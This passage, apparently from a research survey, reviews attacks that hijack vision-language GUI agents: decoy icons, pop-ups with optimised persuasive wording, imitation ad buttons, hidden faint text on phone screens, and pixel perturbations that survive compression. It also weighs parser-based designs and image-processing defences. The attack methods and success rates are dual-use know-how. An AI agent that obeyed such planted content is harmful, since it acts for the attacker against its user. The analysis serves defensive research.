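This function is smooth even when $L$ is a step function, and the two-sided estimate equals its gradient on average. The attacker is therefore descending a smoothed version of the loss, and $h$ controls the amount of smoothing. If $h$ is too small, the changes almost never reach a jump, so both queries in almost every pair return the same loss. If $h$ is too large, the smoothing hides which direction lowers the loss. Xiao and Zheng had run into the same problem when they changed single pixels.

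In a screenshot, $h$ also has a minimum size, because rounding to whole colour values erases changes of less than half a level, and compression can erase somewhat larger ones.

### An attack that sees only the transcribed text

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues tried this method on DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that turns a picture of a page into formatted text. The model's weights are public, but the attack used only the text the model returned. Most black-box attacks get more feedback, such as a probability for every possible answer or at least a label from a fixed list.

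To turn text into a loss, the attack measures how similar two strings are:

$$\rho(a, b) = \frac{2M}{|a| + |b|}$$

$M$ is the total length of the passages that the two strings share in the same order, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the strings. "Page 8" and "Page 3" share five characters, including the space, so their similarity is 10/12, or 0.83. To spoil a transcription, the attacker minimises the new transcription's similarity to the original. To get a chosen text, the attacker minimises 1 minus the similarity to that text.

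A long page gives finer feedback than a short label. Replacing one character in 4,000 lowers the similarity by 0.00025, so the loss falls in many small steps and a random pattern is more likely to lower it by at least one step.

The attack used four patterns per step for up to 20 steps. It made nine queries per step plus one for the original page, or at most 181 queries per page. Each colour value could change by up to 8 levels out of 255 in the main setting, and every query passed the image through JPEG compression.

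The attack failed on all nine English pages that the researchers completed. To succeed, it had to reduce the similarity to 0.05 or less. On Chinese pages, where the goal was to produce a chosen text, the output didn't change at all.

The attack did more damage on the model's official demonstration pages, which the researchers kept out of the formal test. On one of them, the transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model repeated itself, and the similarity fell to 0.057. A correct transcription followed by that much repetition would have scored 0.44, so most of the original text was missing too. On another page, the transcription shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151, but it never included the attacker's target phrase.

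Sun and colleagues present this as a pilot. They hadn't yet compared the attack with random noise, blur or compression alone, or measured how much the output varies when the model reads the same page repeatedly. The demonstration pages don't establish that the search caused the failures, because other changes of the same size might have caused them too.

The failure on the formal pages isn't surprising given the arithmetic above. For a page image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, four patterns give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.001 to the true gradient. The step size is also a problem. The attack updates the image with Adam, which scales the step separately for each colour value, so the first step moves nearly every value by the full learning rate, 7.65 of the 8 levels allowed. In effect, the attack tried a few dozen noise patterns at close to full strength.

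### How much better scores are than text

Image classifiers that return a probability for every class are far easier to attack with queries. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) train a small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work, and use its predictions to choose the next one. They compare this with Square Attack, an older method that adds coloured squares to the image at random until the classifier makes a mistake.

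| Classifier | Success rate | Median queries | Median queries, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small pictures | 100% | 50 | 67 |
| Inception-v3, photographs | 99.2% | 66 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16, photographs | 100% | 79 | 102 |

These attacks had an easier goal, since any wrong class counted as a success. Nearly every query also gave them useful feedback, because a probability moves a little even when the predicted class stays the same. Krone and colleagues' attack needed 579 queries on average when it scored perturbations by plain probabilities, but only 107 when it used logarithms, which magnify small changes.

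For photographs, the attack also searched for a pattern of only 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it. For Inception-v3, the attack then has to choose only 3,072 values instead of 268,203.

Adversarial training can still protect a model against query attacks, though. On a classifier trained on adversarial images, the attack succeeded for 18% of 100 pictures, with a median of 414 queries. Projected gradient descent with full access to the weights also reached 18%.

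A commercial GUI agent returns text and clicks, so it is closer to the OCR model than to these classifiers. No study here has shown that an attacker can steer such an agent with faint noise and output text alone. (The attack that Wu and colleagues made through CLIP also needs no access to the agent's weights, but it computes gradients on other models.)

### Searching for a decoy icon

An attacker has far fewer options to try when searching over icons than over pixel values, and the model can interpret each icon. In an April 2026 decoy study, Yang and colleagues divided this search among three components.

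An editor, itself a vision-language model, receives the screenshot, the user's instruction and the position of the correct element. It describes up to three icons and proposes a place for each. Another component finds the closest match for each description in a large collection of real icons from phones, websites and desktop programs, and pastes it onto the screenshot. The model under attack then receives the edited screenshot and chooses where to click.

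Two rules prevent trivial successes. The planted icon and the correct element must have an IoU below 0.1, so the icon can't cover the element. A separate model must also rate their similarity below 0.6, so the icon can't look too much like the element.

Each round tries three proposals. If all three fail, the attack keeps the best one, judged mainly by how far it moved the click from the correct element, and adds more icons to it in the next round. This distance lets the attack measure progress before it succeeds, much as a similarity score does for text. Five rounds use 15 queries.

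Yang and colleagues ran this search against UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 885 screenshots and tested the resulting images on all 19 models. For each model, they counted only screenshots it had handled correctly without planted icons. The table gives the percentage of these screenshots on which the model missed the right element. Random icons had a budget of 15.

| Model | Random icons | Decoys, one round | Decoys, five rounds |
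|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.3 | 24.6 | 56.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4 | 23.9 | 51.7 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 13.8 | 14.3 | 37.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6 | 13.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.5 | 9.1 | 25.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 22.2 |

The other models fell within this range, except Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 87%. That model handled only 11% of the original screenshots correctly, and random icons alone made it miss on 82% of those.

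Decoys fooled larger general-purpose models less often. The rate fell from 39% for the smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, to 25% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Size didn't reliably help models trained specifically for interfaces, and the larger OpenCUA did slightly worse than the smaller one. Being better at whole tasks didn't always make a model harder to fool, either: EvoCUA-32B led the open models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, but decoys fooled it more often than they fooled Qwen3-VL-32B.

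Attack success rose steeply as the first three chosen icons were added and then largely levelled off, reaching about 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with six icons. With random icons, which models rarely clicked, success rose slowly and steadily. The random icons apparently only disturbed the model, while the chosen ones attracted its clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked directly on a decoy in 15% of cases, about two-thirds of its misses.

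### What made the decoys work

The choice of icon mattered more than its position. When Yang and colleagues kept the editor's descriptions but placed the icons randomly, the success rate on UI-TARS fell only from 33% to 27%. Two other search methods, adapted from earlier black-box attacks and limited to the same number of queries, reached about 18%.

Replacing Qwen3-VL-Plus with a stronger editor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised the rate from 33% to 42% on UI-TARS and from 22% to 27% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. The paper attributes the second increase to weaknesses shared by the editor and its target, which are the same model. But that increase was no larger than the one on UI-TARS, so Claude being better at finding decoys in general would explain it equally well.

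The headline rates count a screenshot as a success if any of up to 15 versions fooled the model. On UI-TARS, the first version alone succeeded in 6% of cases, which is closer to the rate an attacker could expect if they had to publish one version and couldn't revise it.

The paper also claims that making one proposal a round works almost as well as making three, with 31% against 33% on UI-TARS after five rounds. But the published rates rise steadily in the order of the 15 attempts, so the figures for one proposal a round probably include all three proposals from earlier rounds. If so, they can't show that five queries would be enough.

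The attacker can also put icons almost anywhere on the screen. A site owner could nearly do that on their own pages, but an advertiser could not. The test ends after one click, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would notice the mistake on the next screenshot and recover.

### Does wording matter more than appearance?

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EVA*, searched over the wording of a pop-up that imitates a system message. To test whether the pop-up's appearance matters, they first kept the text fixed on 100 tasks and varied the size, horizontal position and text colour, in 18 combinations. Depending on the combination, the agent clicked the attacker's button in 13.3% to 19.4% of tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in 28.3% to 40.0% with GPT-4V. Red text sometimes lowered the rate.

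Changing the wording had a much larger effect. In the main experiment, it raised success from 16% to 68% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 24% to 61% for GPT-4V.

This supports the paper's conclusion that wording matters more, but the comparison isn't quite even. An automated search chose the wording using feedback from the agent, while the appearance came from a fixed set of plain white windows. A search over appearance might have found, for example, a window that exactly matched the website's style. Appearance also mattered for GPT-4V, where the best one beat the worst by 11.7 percentage points, or about 40% of the lower rate.

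The search keeps the window's appearance fixed and revises its text according to how the attack fails. If the agent clicks the button, the attack has succeeded. If it closes the window, the next version is written to look more trustworthy. If it ignores the window, the next version is written to look more urgent. When the click alone doesn't show which of these happened, another language model reads the agent's written reasoning to find out. The search runs for at most five rounds, and successful searches needed 1.2 to 1.7 revisions on average, depending on the model.

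The kind of message that succeeded varied by agent. Of the 129 messages that succeeded against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 126 relied on trust, while 117 of the 154 that succeeded against GUI-Owl-7B relied on urgency.

Lu and colleagues then had a reasoning model extract general rules from the successful attempts. With these rules, a language model can write a new message for a given type of website without querying the agent or knowing what the user asked for. The researchers tested such messages on copies of four websites with 252 tasks. The table compares them, in percent, with the unrevised messages and with messages from a language model that didn't have the rules:

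| Agent's model | Unrevised messages | Language model without rules | With EVA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.4 | 54.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.2 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4V | 23.6 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.6 | 41.9 | 59.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.1 | 34.0 | 59.3 |

Messages revised by a general language model without any rules did much better than unrevised ones, so part of the improvement needs no search. The rules also did not help everywhere. On the copy of Gmail, GPT-4V clicked in only 18.5% of tasks when the rules were used, compared with 26.4% for unrevised messages.

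The paper suggests that safety training makes agents more vulnerable because it trains them to follow messages that seem to come from the system. Its evidence is that attacks on GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL-8B needed the fewest revisions to succeed. But these models differ from the others in many ways besides their safety training, so this result doesn't establish that safety training is the cause.

All five models are also fairly old or small, and the tests in *ANGLER* showed that newer models are much better at ignoring planted content. EVA's rates are therefore weak evidence about current commercial agents, though a search aimed at those agents might find wording that works better than the content in *ANGLER*.

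### Advertisements that imitate page elements

In *Magnetic Ads*, an undated student project at the University of Washington, Navot made advertisements that contain an imitation of the button an agent is looking for. Disreputable websites have long used this trick on people.

The project tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo, an open vision-language model, by asking each where to click to get a deal. For each model, the project needed fewer than five queries to find an advertisement that fooled it in all three trials.

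Three successes in a row are very little evidence, because an advertisement that worked only 37% of the time would still achieve that in about one case in twenty. The models also only had to point at a place on a screenshot. The advertisements would probably not fool a person, so a website that reviews its advertisements could reject them. The method is plausible mainly because it resembles the decoy icons, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly.

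Navot also altered ordinary advertisements invisibly, but that version uses gradients. It targeted a small YOLOv8 detector that the project had trained on about 60 screenshots from three shopping websites, and it made the detector find a search bar and purchase buttons inside the advertisement. The attack stopped working on devices with a different screen resolution, whereas an imitation button should still look like a button at another size.

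### Text that people can't see

Users may notice imitation buttons and pop-ups because these appear in plain view on the screen. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for content that appears in a phone agent's screenshot but isn't noticeable to the person holding the phone. The attacker needs an app on the phone, but the owner doesn't need to have unlocked the phone's system software.

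An attacker's app that has permission to draw over other apps can cover the screen with almost transparent text. Black text at 3% opacity lowers the colour values of a white background from 255 to about 247. That change of 8 levels is similar in size to the faint perturbations that other attacks compute with thousands of gradient steps. This attack needs no optimisation because vision-language models can already read text.

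Zhang and colleagues rendered a short neutral sentence at opacities from 2% to 20% and checked whether six models could read it. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it in all 20 trials at every level. Qwen3-VL-Plus missed it once, at 2%. The weakest model, AutoGLM-Phone, read it in 18 of 20 trials at 2% and 19 at 5%.

The paper assumes that people don't notice text below 5% opacity, which may be optimistic. On a plain white background, text at 3% opacity gives off about 7% less light than its surroundings, and an attentive person might well see it. A busy photograph would hide it better.

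Another method uses the shape of the phone. A screenshot is a full rectangle, but many phones have rounded corners and an opening for the camera, so some captured pixels never appear on the physical display. If a corner has radius $R$, the hidden strip at a distance $y$ from the top edge has the width

$$w = R - \sqrt{R^2 - (R - y)^2}$$

On a Google Pixel 4, the radius is 132 pixels. At 12 pixels from the top, the strip is about 77 pixels wide, enough for a few small words. All five agent frameworks in the study recognised text in these strips.

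The test with transparent text measured only whether agents read the text, not whether they obeyed it. In a further experiment that measured actions, planted text made four of the five frameworks start a harmless program on the computer that controlled the phone, in all 20 trials of each. Their code passed the model's output to the computer's command line without checking it. But Zhang and colleagues don't report this result by opacity, so it doesn't show how often the attack works with text that people can't see.

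Four of the frameworks also save each screenshot to storage that other apps can change, then read it a fraction of a second later. An app with storage permission can alter the file before the framework reads it, which worked in at least 19 of 20 trials. The altered content never appears on the screen. To keep it faint in saved copies too, the researchers changed only the image's colour components, not its brightness. Models recognised an app's logo in an image that looks plain white to a person.

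Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send such pictures through a messaging service, without an app on the phone. This would make the attack much easier to spread. However, messaging services usually compress pictures, and common forms of compression store colour less precisely than brightness, so the hidden content might not survive.

### Repeated queries, a copy, or one exposure

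An attacker rarely gets to query another person's agent. The usual alternative is to practise on a copy, such as an open model or the attacker's own account with the same commercial service. How closely the copy must match depends on the method:

| Method | Queries while preparing | What the copy must match | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate with 20 patterns | 41 a step, for many steps | Probably the exact model and image processing | Exact pixel values |
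| Decoy icons | Up to 15 for each screenshot | The page and the instruction, but not the model | Several places on the page |
| EVA | Up to five rounds for each example, then none | The type of website | A pop-up over the page |
| Imitation advertisement | Fewer than five | The kind of button that the agent wants | An advertising space |
| Hidden text | None needed to make it readable | Nothing specific | An app on the phone |

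EVA's search sometimes relies on the agent's written reasoning, which a company selling the agent can withhold or show only in summary. The final messages don't depend on that reasoning.

Website owners can partly do without a copy, because their pages can record where visitors click. Each visit by an agent works like a query, although the owner doesn't see the agent's text. Someone who only supplies an advertisement learns less, usually just whether the agent clicked on it. Ordinary visits to a website also wouldn't attract attention, as large numbers of similar requests to a commercial service might.

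Attacks that rely on a single exposure can still be useful to an attacker at low success rates if many agents see them. If 1,000 agents saw a decoy that worked 6% of the time on first exposure, as on UI-TARS, about 60 would click in the wrong place, and the attacker wouldn't need to know in advance which ones.

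## Whether a separate parser makes an agent more robust

Removing the screen parser eliminates several of the neural networks that attackers have exploited. But a parser also hinders attackers, and end-to-end models have their own weaknesses.

### What a parser gives the attacker

A parser adds models to an agent, often ones with public weights. Wu and colleagues had more success attacking an agent through its open-weight captioner than attacking an agent without captions, but they used a different attack for each.

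Wu and colleagues also tested an agent whose model proposes several actions while a second component scores them. When the scorer received clean captions, it lowered the captioner attack's success from 31% to 26%. When both components received adversarial captions, success rose to 38%. An extra component helps if the attacker can't influence its input, but otherwise it can give the attacker another way to succeed. The attacker can influence a screen parser's input, because that input is only a screenshot that includes the attacker's pixels.

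The list also omits the parser's uncertainty. If an entry reads "Settings", the main model can't determine from the list whether the word was printed on the screen or inferred by a captioner.

### What it gives the defender

Attackers can't compute gradients through the parser's discrete steps, but they can work around this by holding the parser's output fixed. A parser that the attacker had never seen weakened malicious image patches but did not stop them.

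An agent that answers with an element number can click only on listed elements, so an attack can't shift its click to an arbitrary point. This protection is limited because an attacker's button will often be on the list too. The restriction also hinders the user's task when the parser misses a real element. Gurbuz and colleagues show desktop screenshots where OmniParser V2 does this.

Defenders can inspect the parser's list of screen elements before the model acts on it. An end-to-end model could write a similar list on request, but general models were much worse at this than OmniParser in Mu and colleagues' tests.

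It's less clear that text is easier to check than a picture. Liao and colleagues took 50 test cases in which planted instructions had fooled agents most often and tried to detect the instructions automatically. LlamaFirewall, which uses a small text classifier, received the accessibility tree and flagged none of them. PromptArmor asks a general language model to look for planted instructions, and the researchers adapted it to accept screenshots as well. It detected these shares, in percent:

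| Model that PromptArmor used | From the accessibility tree | From the screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 10 | 10 |

### A tree is not a parser

Most studies that compare agent designs give the agent an accessibility tree or page source instead of the output of a pixel-based parser. An attacker who controls only an image usually can't change how the tree describes the other elements, so the tree gives the model a partly independent source of information about the screen. A pixel-based parser reads the same pixels as the model, so one misleading image can corrupt both the screenshot and the parser's list of elements.

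An accessibility tree can contain things that never appear on the screen. *Not an A11y* (2026) describes Android apps that show the user harmless content while exposing an extra malicious entry to the agent through the tree. A pixel-based parser would miss that entry, which protects the agent from this attack.

### The same pop-ups, with and without numbered boxes

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested two agent designs with the same five models on 50 easy desktop tasks. One agent received a plain screenshot, and the other received a screenshot with numbered boxes, plus the accessibility tree. Each pop-up contained a phrase based on the user's request, the coordinates to click, and an "OK" button. For the second agent, the tree also contained a misleading description of the pop-up.

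The table gives the share of steps with a pop-up in which the agent clicked on it, and the share of tasks completed when there were no pop-ups, in percent:

| Model | Clicked, plain screenshot | Clicked, numbered boxes | Completed, plain screenshot | Completed, numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.3 | 91.8 | 18 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 95.8 | 91.2 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | 88.7 | 6 | 18 |
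| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 22 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 22 | 58 |

The average click rates, 93.0% and 92.4%, are nearly equal, but rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear. The pop-ups also gave the exact position to click, which made up for the plain-screenshot agents' main weakness, finding positions.

With GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers also tried pop-ups that asked for a click without giving a position. The plain-screenshot agent clicked on these in 11.3% of steps, and the agent with numbered boxes in 72.8%. The boxes made the pop-up easier to select, just as they did for the elements the user needed. Newer models are better at grounding, so inaccurate clicking probably protects them much less.

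The tree's text also affected how often agents clicked. When the researchers removed the pop-up's description from the tree and left the picture unchanged, the click rate of the agent with numbered boxes fell from 91.8% to 68.1%. They then read the agents' reasoning in 50 successful attacks on each design. The agent with numbered boxes mentioned the phrase based on the user's request in 62% of cases and the "OK" button in 6%. The plain-screenshot agent mentioned the phrase in 2% of cases and the button in 52%.

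Text sometimes made the agent more careful. When a fake virus warning replaced the phrase about the user's task, the plain-screenshot agent clicked in 90.0% of steps, but the agent with numbered boxes clicked in 58.3%. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that safety training on text explains the difference.

A wrong element number can also do more damage than a wrong coordinate. In VisualWebArena, when pop-ups named a random element, GPT-4o clicked on the pop-up itself in only 4.1% of steps but completed just 34.7% of its tasks, compared with 45.8% under the standard pop-ups. Every random number belonged to a working control, and the agent had trouble recovering. The test software ignored clicks on the pop-ups themselves, so the standard attack did little more than waste steps, but it could do much more harm on a real malicious site.

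### Adding structure to the same model

Liao and colleagues ran agents on pages with planted written instructions, first with screenshots alone and then with the accessibility tree as well. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. The table also shows success on ordinary tasks, all in percent:

| Agent | Attack, screenshot | Attack, with tree | Ordinary tasks, screenshot | Ordinary tasks, with tree |
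|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4 | 33.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3 | 33.5 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use agent | 31.2 | 16.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use agent | 42.9 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 84.4 |

Some of the improvement in the two specialised agents in the last rows may just mean that the tree made them less capable. That explanation fits the first three agents poorly, because their ordinary results barely changed. Those three also attempted the attacker's task less often when they had the tree. This is fairly good evidence that structured text can help a model resist an attacker's written instructions, but it doesn't cover faint perturbations or lists that come from pixels.

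One agent, OpenAI's Operator, didn't benefit from the tree. When its safety checks were on, attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time without the tree and 8.5% with it. When the checks were off and it used screenshots alone, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time, so the checks made a larger difference than the tree did for any agent.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the reverse experiment, which added screenshots to an agent that already had the tree. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 trials with the tree alone and 11 of 105 with both. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a true increase of almost 10 percentage points.

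Comparisons between whole agent frameworks can suggest the opposite. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), models in the Browser-Use framework, which supplies page structure along with a screenshot, typically began to follow planted instructions in 100% of cases on Amazon, Booking and BBC pages. On Amazon pages in a computer use framework, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 5.6% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 47.8%. However, the frameworks differ in much more than page structure, and changing the model within the computer use framework changed the result by 42 percentage points.

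### Seven agents and everyday interference

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, measured how seven agents coped with 42 kinds of ordinary interference, such as cookie banners, tiny text and incoming calls. All the agents used GPT-5.5 except Claude Computer Use, which used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at a task, and one success was enough. The last column of the table shows how much the share of completed tasks fell under visual noise, relative to its level without noise:

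| Agent | What it receives | How it selects a target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, OCR text and icon positions | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshot and element text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | Element | 41.4% |
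| AppAgent | Marked screenshot and the phone's own description | Element | 62.5% |
| OpenManus | Text from its tools | Tool call | 6.2% |

The three agents that click coordinates lost less than the three that select elements. OpenManus, which does neither, had the smallest loss. The researchers suggest that an agent that clicks directly depends less on first identifying the element correctly. They treat this as exploratory because the agents also differ in platform, control software, and how they plan and recover from mistakes.

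Grouping the agents by whether they use coordinates or select elements also doesn't separate those with a screen parser from those without. Mobile-Agent-E is the only one of the seven that gets OCR text and icon positions, and it belongs to the group that did better. The three agents that select elements get them from page source or from the phone's own description of the screen. On the web, the noise came from changes to the pages' code, so it could disrupt the page structure as well as the picture. The results are therefore not evidence against parsers like OmniParser.

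The phone results also rest on very few tasks. Each phone agent completed 14 of 35 tasks without noise, and the losses of 12.5% and 62.5% are consistent with losing one and five tasks out of eight. If the two agents were equally robust, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time.

Relative losses also make weak agents look less robust. Across all kinds of noise, Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4% and WebVoyager from 31.3% to 17.9%. Both lost 13 to 14 points, but the relative losses are 16.6% and 42.9%.

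An agent can keep finishing tasks under noise and still become less safe. Claude Computer Use completed almost as many tasks under visual noise, but across all types of noise, its share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the five desktop and web agents.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in an end-to-end model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, using another benchmark named *AgentHijack* (separate from the attack study of the same name). The model clicked on pop-ups while its target was in full view, and its clicks drifted when subtitles or stray marks appeared on the screen.

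### Places where grounding models fail on their own

Some failures of end-to-end models depend on where an element is. *SCREENHAYSTACK* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed each of three icons at every position of a 40 by 40 grid on ten high-resolution screenshots and asked models to click on it. This gave 30 tests per position and 48,000 per model. The instruction for each icon stayed the same, so consistent differences in results between positions are mostly due to the position itself.

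All five models had "blind zones", areas where their accuracy was much lower. The researchers then checked real targets from ScreenSpot-Pro, comparing those in each model's weakest fifth of the screen with the rest. All figures are in percent:

| Model | Positions with accuracy below 80% | Accuracy at those positions | Real targets outside the weakest fifth | Real targets inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
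| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.2 | 70.5 | 52.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6 | 19.5 | 54.7 | 47.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.3 | 66.5 | 49.0 | 34.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 62.8 | 64.8 | 40.9 | 30.6 |
| UI-Venus-Ground-7B | 22.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 41.9 |

With only 30 tests at each position, some positions will look weak by chance, but a further experiment makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole pattern. Li and colleagues shifted real screenshots so that pixels leaving one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Moving a target into the weakest fifth lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1 points. Shifts that kept targets in the same kind of area changed accuracy by less than one point.

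Uneven training data is one likely cause of blind zones. After fine-tuning on examples with no targets in one two-dimensional area of the screen, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 77.4% on a test covering the whole screen. It scored 94.4% when the gap depended only on horizontal position and 95.3% when it depended only on vertical position. Gaps in coverage can therefore create blind zones, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the ones in existing models.

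A site owner who knew a model's blind zones could put the real button in one and a decoy outside them, without changing the pixels of either. Li and colleagues tested neither this attack nor a screen parser. A parser that uses a YOLO detector may depend less on position, because the detector applies the same filters across the whole image.

*UIAnchor* (2026), which proposes a two-stage parser for phone agents, states that detector-based parsers also fail on unfamiliar icon styles and apps, while single models can overlook small elements. It attributes over half of failures to errors in perception.

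### Random noise and chosen changes

An agent that copes well with ordinary interference may still be easy to attack. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model's output responds to each of $d$ colour values with the same strength $m$, and each value can change by $\epsilon$. Random increases and decreases mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose every one to push in the same direction:

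$$\text{random} \approx \epsilon m \sqrt{d} \qquad\qquad \text{chosen} = \epsilon m d$$

The chosen change is $\sqrt{d}$ times as strong as the random one, or about 1,660 times for a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels. Real models aren't this simple, but the direction of the effect matches Zhao and colleagues' tests on grounding models, where random noise and blur did little damage compared with PGD.

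The same distinction applies to visible content. GPT-4-Turbo clicked on Zhang, Yu and Yang's blank pop-ups in 2.4% of steps when given plain screenshots and 3.7% when given screenshots with numbered boxes, compared with over 90% for their pop-ups with text. Yang and colleagues saw a similar contrast between random icons and chosen decoys. RealGUINoise and ScreenHaystack therefore can't rank designs by resistance to attack, although they can suggest where an attacker might look first.

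### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A test of whether a separate parser makes an agent more robust has to keep the underlying model the same. MobileAgent and SeeClick differ in model as well as design, so comparing how they respond to planted text doesn't isolate the effect of the parser. The same problem affects comparisons of Claude Computer Use with Browser-Use. Even using the same model may not be enough if its training favours one design. In *D-GARA* (2025), Gemini 2.5's success on phone tasks fell by almost 35% when it had to work out coordinates from the screenshot instead of taking them from the app's structure. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained for interfaces, lost less. One solution would be to fine-tune the same base model for each design with the same amount of data.

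Four versions of one agent would separate the main effects:

| What the model receives | What it answers with | What the comparison with the previous version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Coordinates | – |
| Screenshot and the parser's list | Coordinates | The effect of the list |
| Marked screenshot and the parser's list | Element number | The effect of drawing boxes and limiting targets |
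| Marked screenshot and a list checked by people | Element number | The effect of the parser's own errors |

The tasks, screen resolution and number of steps should also be the same. The attacker should control the same part of the screen, with the same limit on pixel changes, the same knowledge and the same amount of computing power. But the attacker should prepare a new attack for each version. An image made for one prompt may fail on another just because the text has changed, which would make the second version look more robust than it is.

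Researchers would also need to report how often the agent completes its task without an attack, and to count how often it tries to follow the attacker's instructions separately from how often it succeeds, so that they don't mistake a clumsy agent for a secure one. They would need about 200 independent trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 10% and 20%, roughly twice as many as in the TRAP comparison.

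## Defences and how well they hold

A fair test of a defence needs a new, adaptive attack, built by someone who knows the defence and is trying to get past it. An attack made before the defence existed may fail only because the image has changed slightly. Athalye and colleagues say the designer should start only once the defence is completely specified, and start again if it changes.

### Compressing, blurring and resizing the screenshot

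The simplest defences alter the screenshot before any model receives it, for example by JPEG compression. JPEG describes each small block of pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. Suppose the step is 20 and one pattern has a strength of 43, which rounds to 40. If a perturbation raises the strength to 49, it still rounds to 40, so compression removes the perturbation. If a perturbation raises the strength to 51, it rounds to 60, so compression turns a change of 8 into a change of 20. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which erase more of both the perturbation and the picture.

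Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so changes that alternate rapidly between lighter and darker cancel out. Mild versions of both defences stopped most *MissClick* attacks, but those attacks were designed without accounting for the processing.

Attacks that take compression into account recover much of their strength. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, perturbed one of five product pictures in an online shop so that it drew most of the model's visual attention. An agent built on Qwen3-VL then chose that product in 93.3% of trials, compared with about 20% for the unaltered picture. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites results for this attack under JPEG compression. Compression at quality 75 lowered its success rate to 21.6%, about the level of chance. Optimising the picture to withstand compression raised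 the rate to 53.3%.

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger recovery on a different kind of model, one in which someone has already planted a hidden weakness. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success to zero at every quality tested, and so did every blur except the weakest. When the attack was adapted to each defence, it succeeded in 82.5% to 93.0% of cases against JPEG, using a differentiable approximation of the compression, and in 97.0% to 98.0% against blur. The planted weakness probably made this recovery easier than it would be against an ordinary agent.

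The attacker doesn't need to know the exact JPEG quality setting. Lin and colleagues prepared perturbations of up to 8 levels per colour value that could survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95, and tested them on questions about photographs containing text. Accuracy under attack was 60.1% with compression at quality 30, 66.9% at quality 20 and 76.7% at quality 10, so the defence worked better the further the quality fell below the range the attacker had prepared for. They then added a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10, which lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 58.5% with a differentiable version of JPEG at quality 20.

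Random resizing and cropping also make the attacker's task harder, because the attacker can't know which version of the screenshot the model will receive. One 2018 defence enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position on a slightly larger canvas. The developers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they considered an attack over many more random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried one out using expectation over transformation (EOT), and accuracy fell to 0%. They counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten random trials.

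They also broke defences that included cropping, JPEG compression and reducing the number of colours. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence, which had kept more than 60% in its developers' tests. These are old results on classifiers, but the technique applies directly to screenshots.

Current attacks on agents can still be sensitive to size. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, hijacked web agents with a picture of about 300 by 300 pixels, and report that the attack weakens when the agent uses a different screen resolution. They expect random resizing and cropping during optimisation would solve this, but didn't test it.

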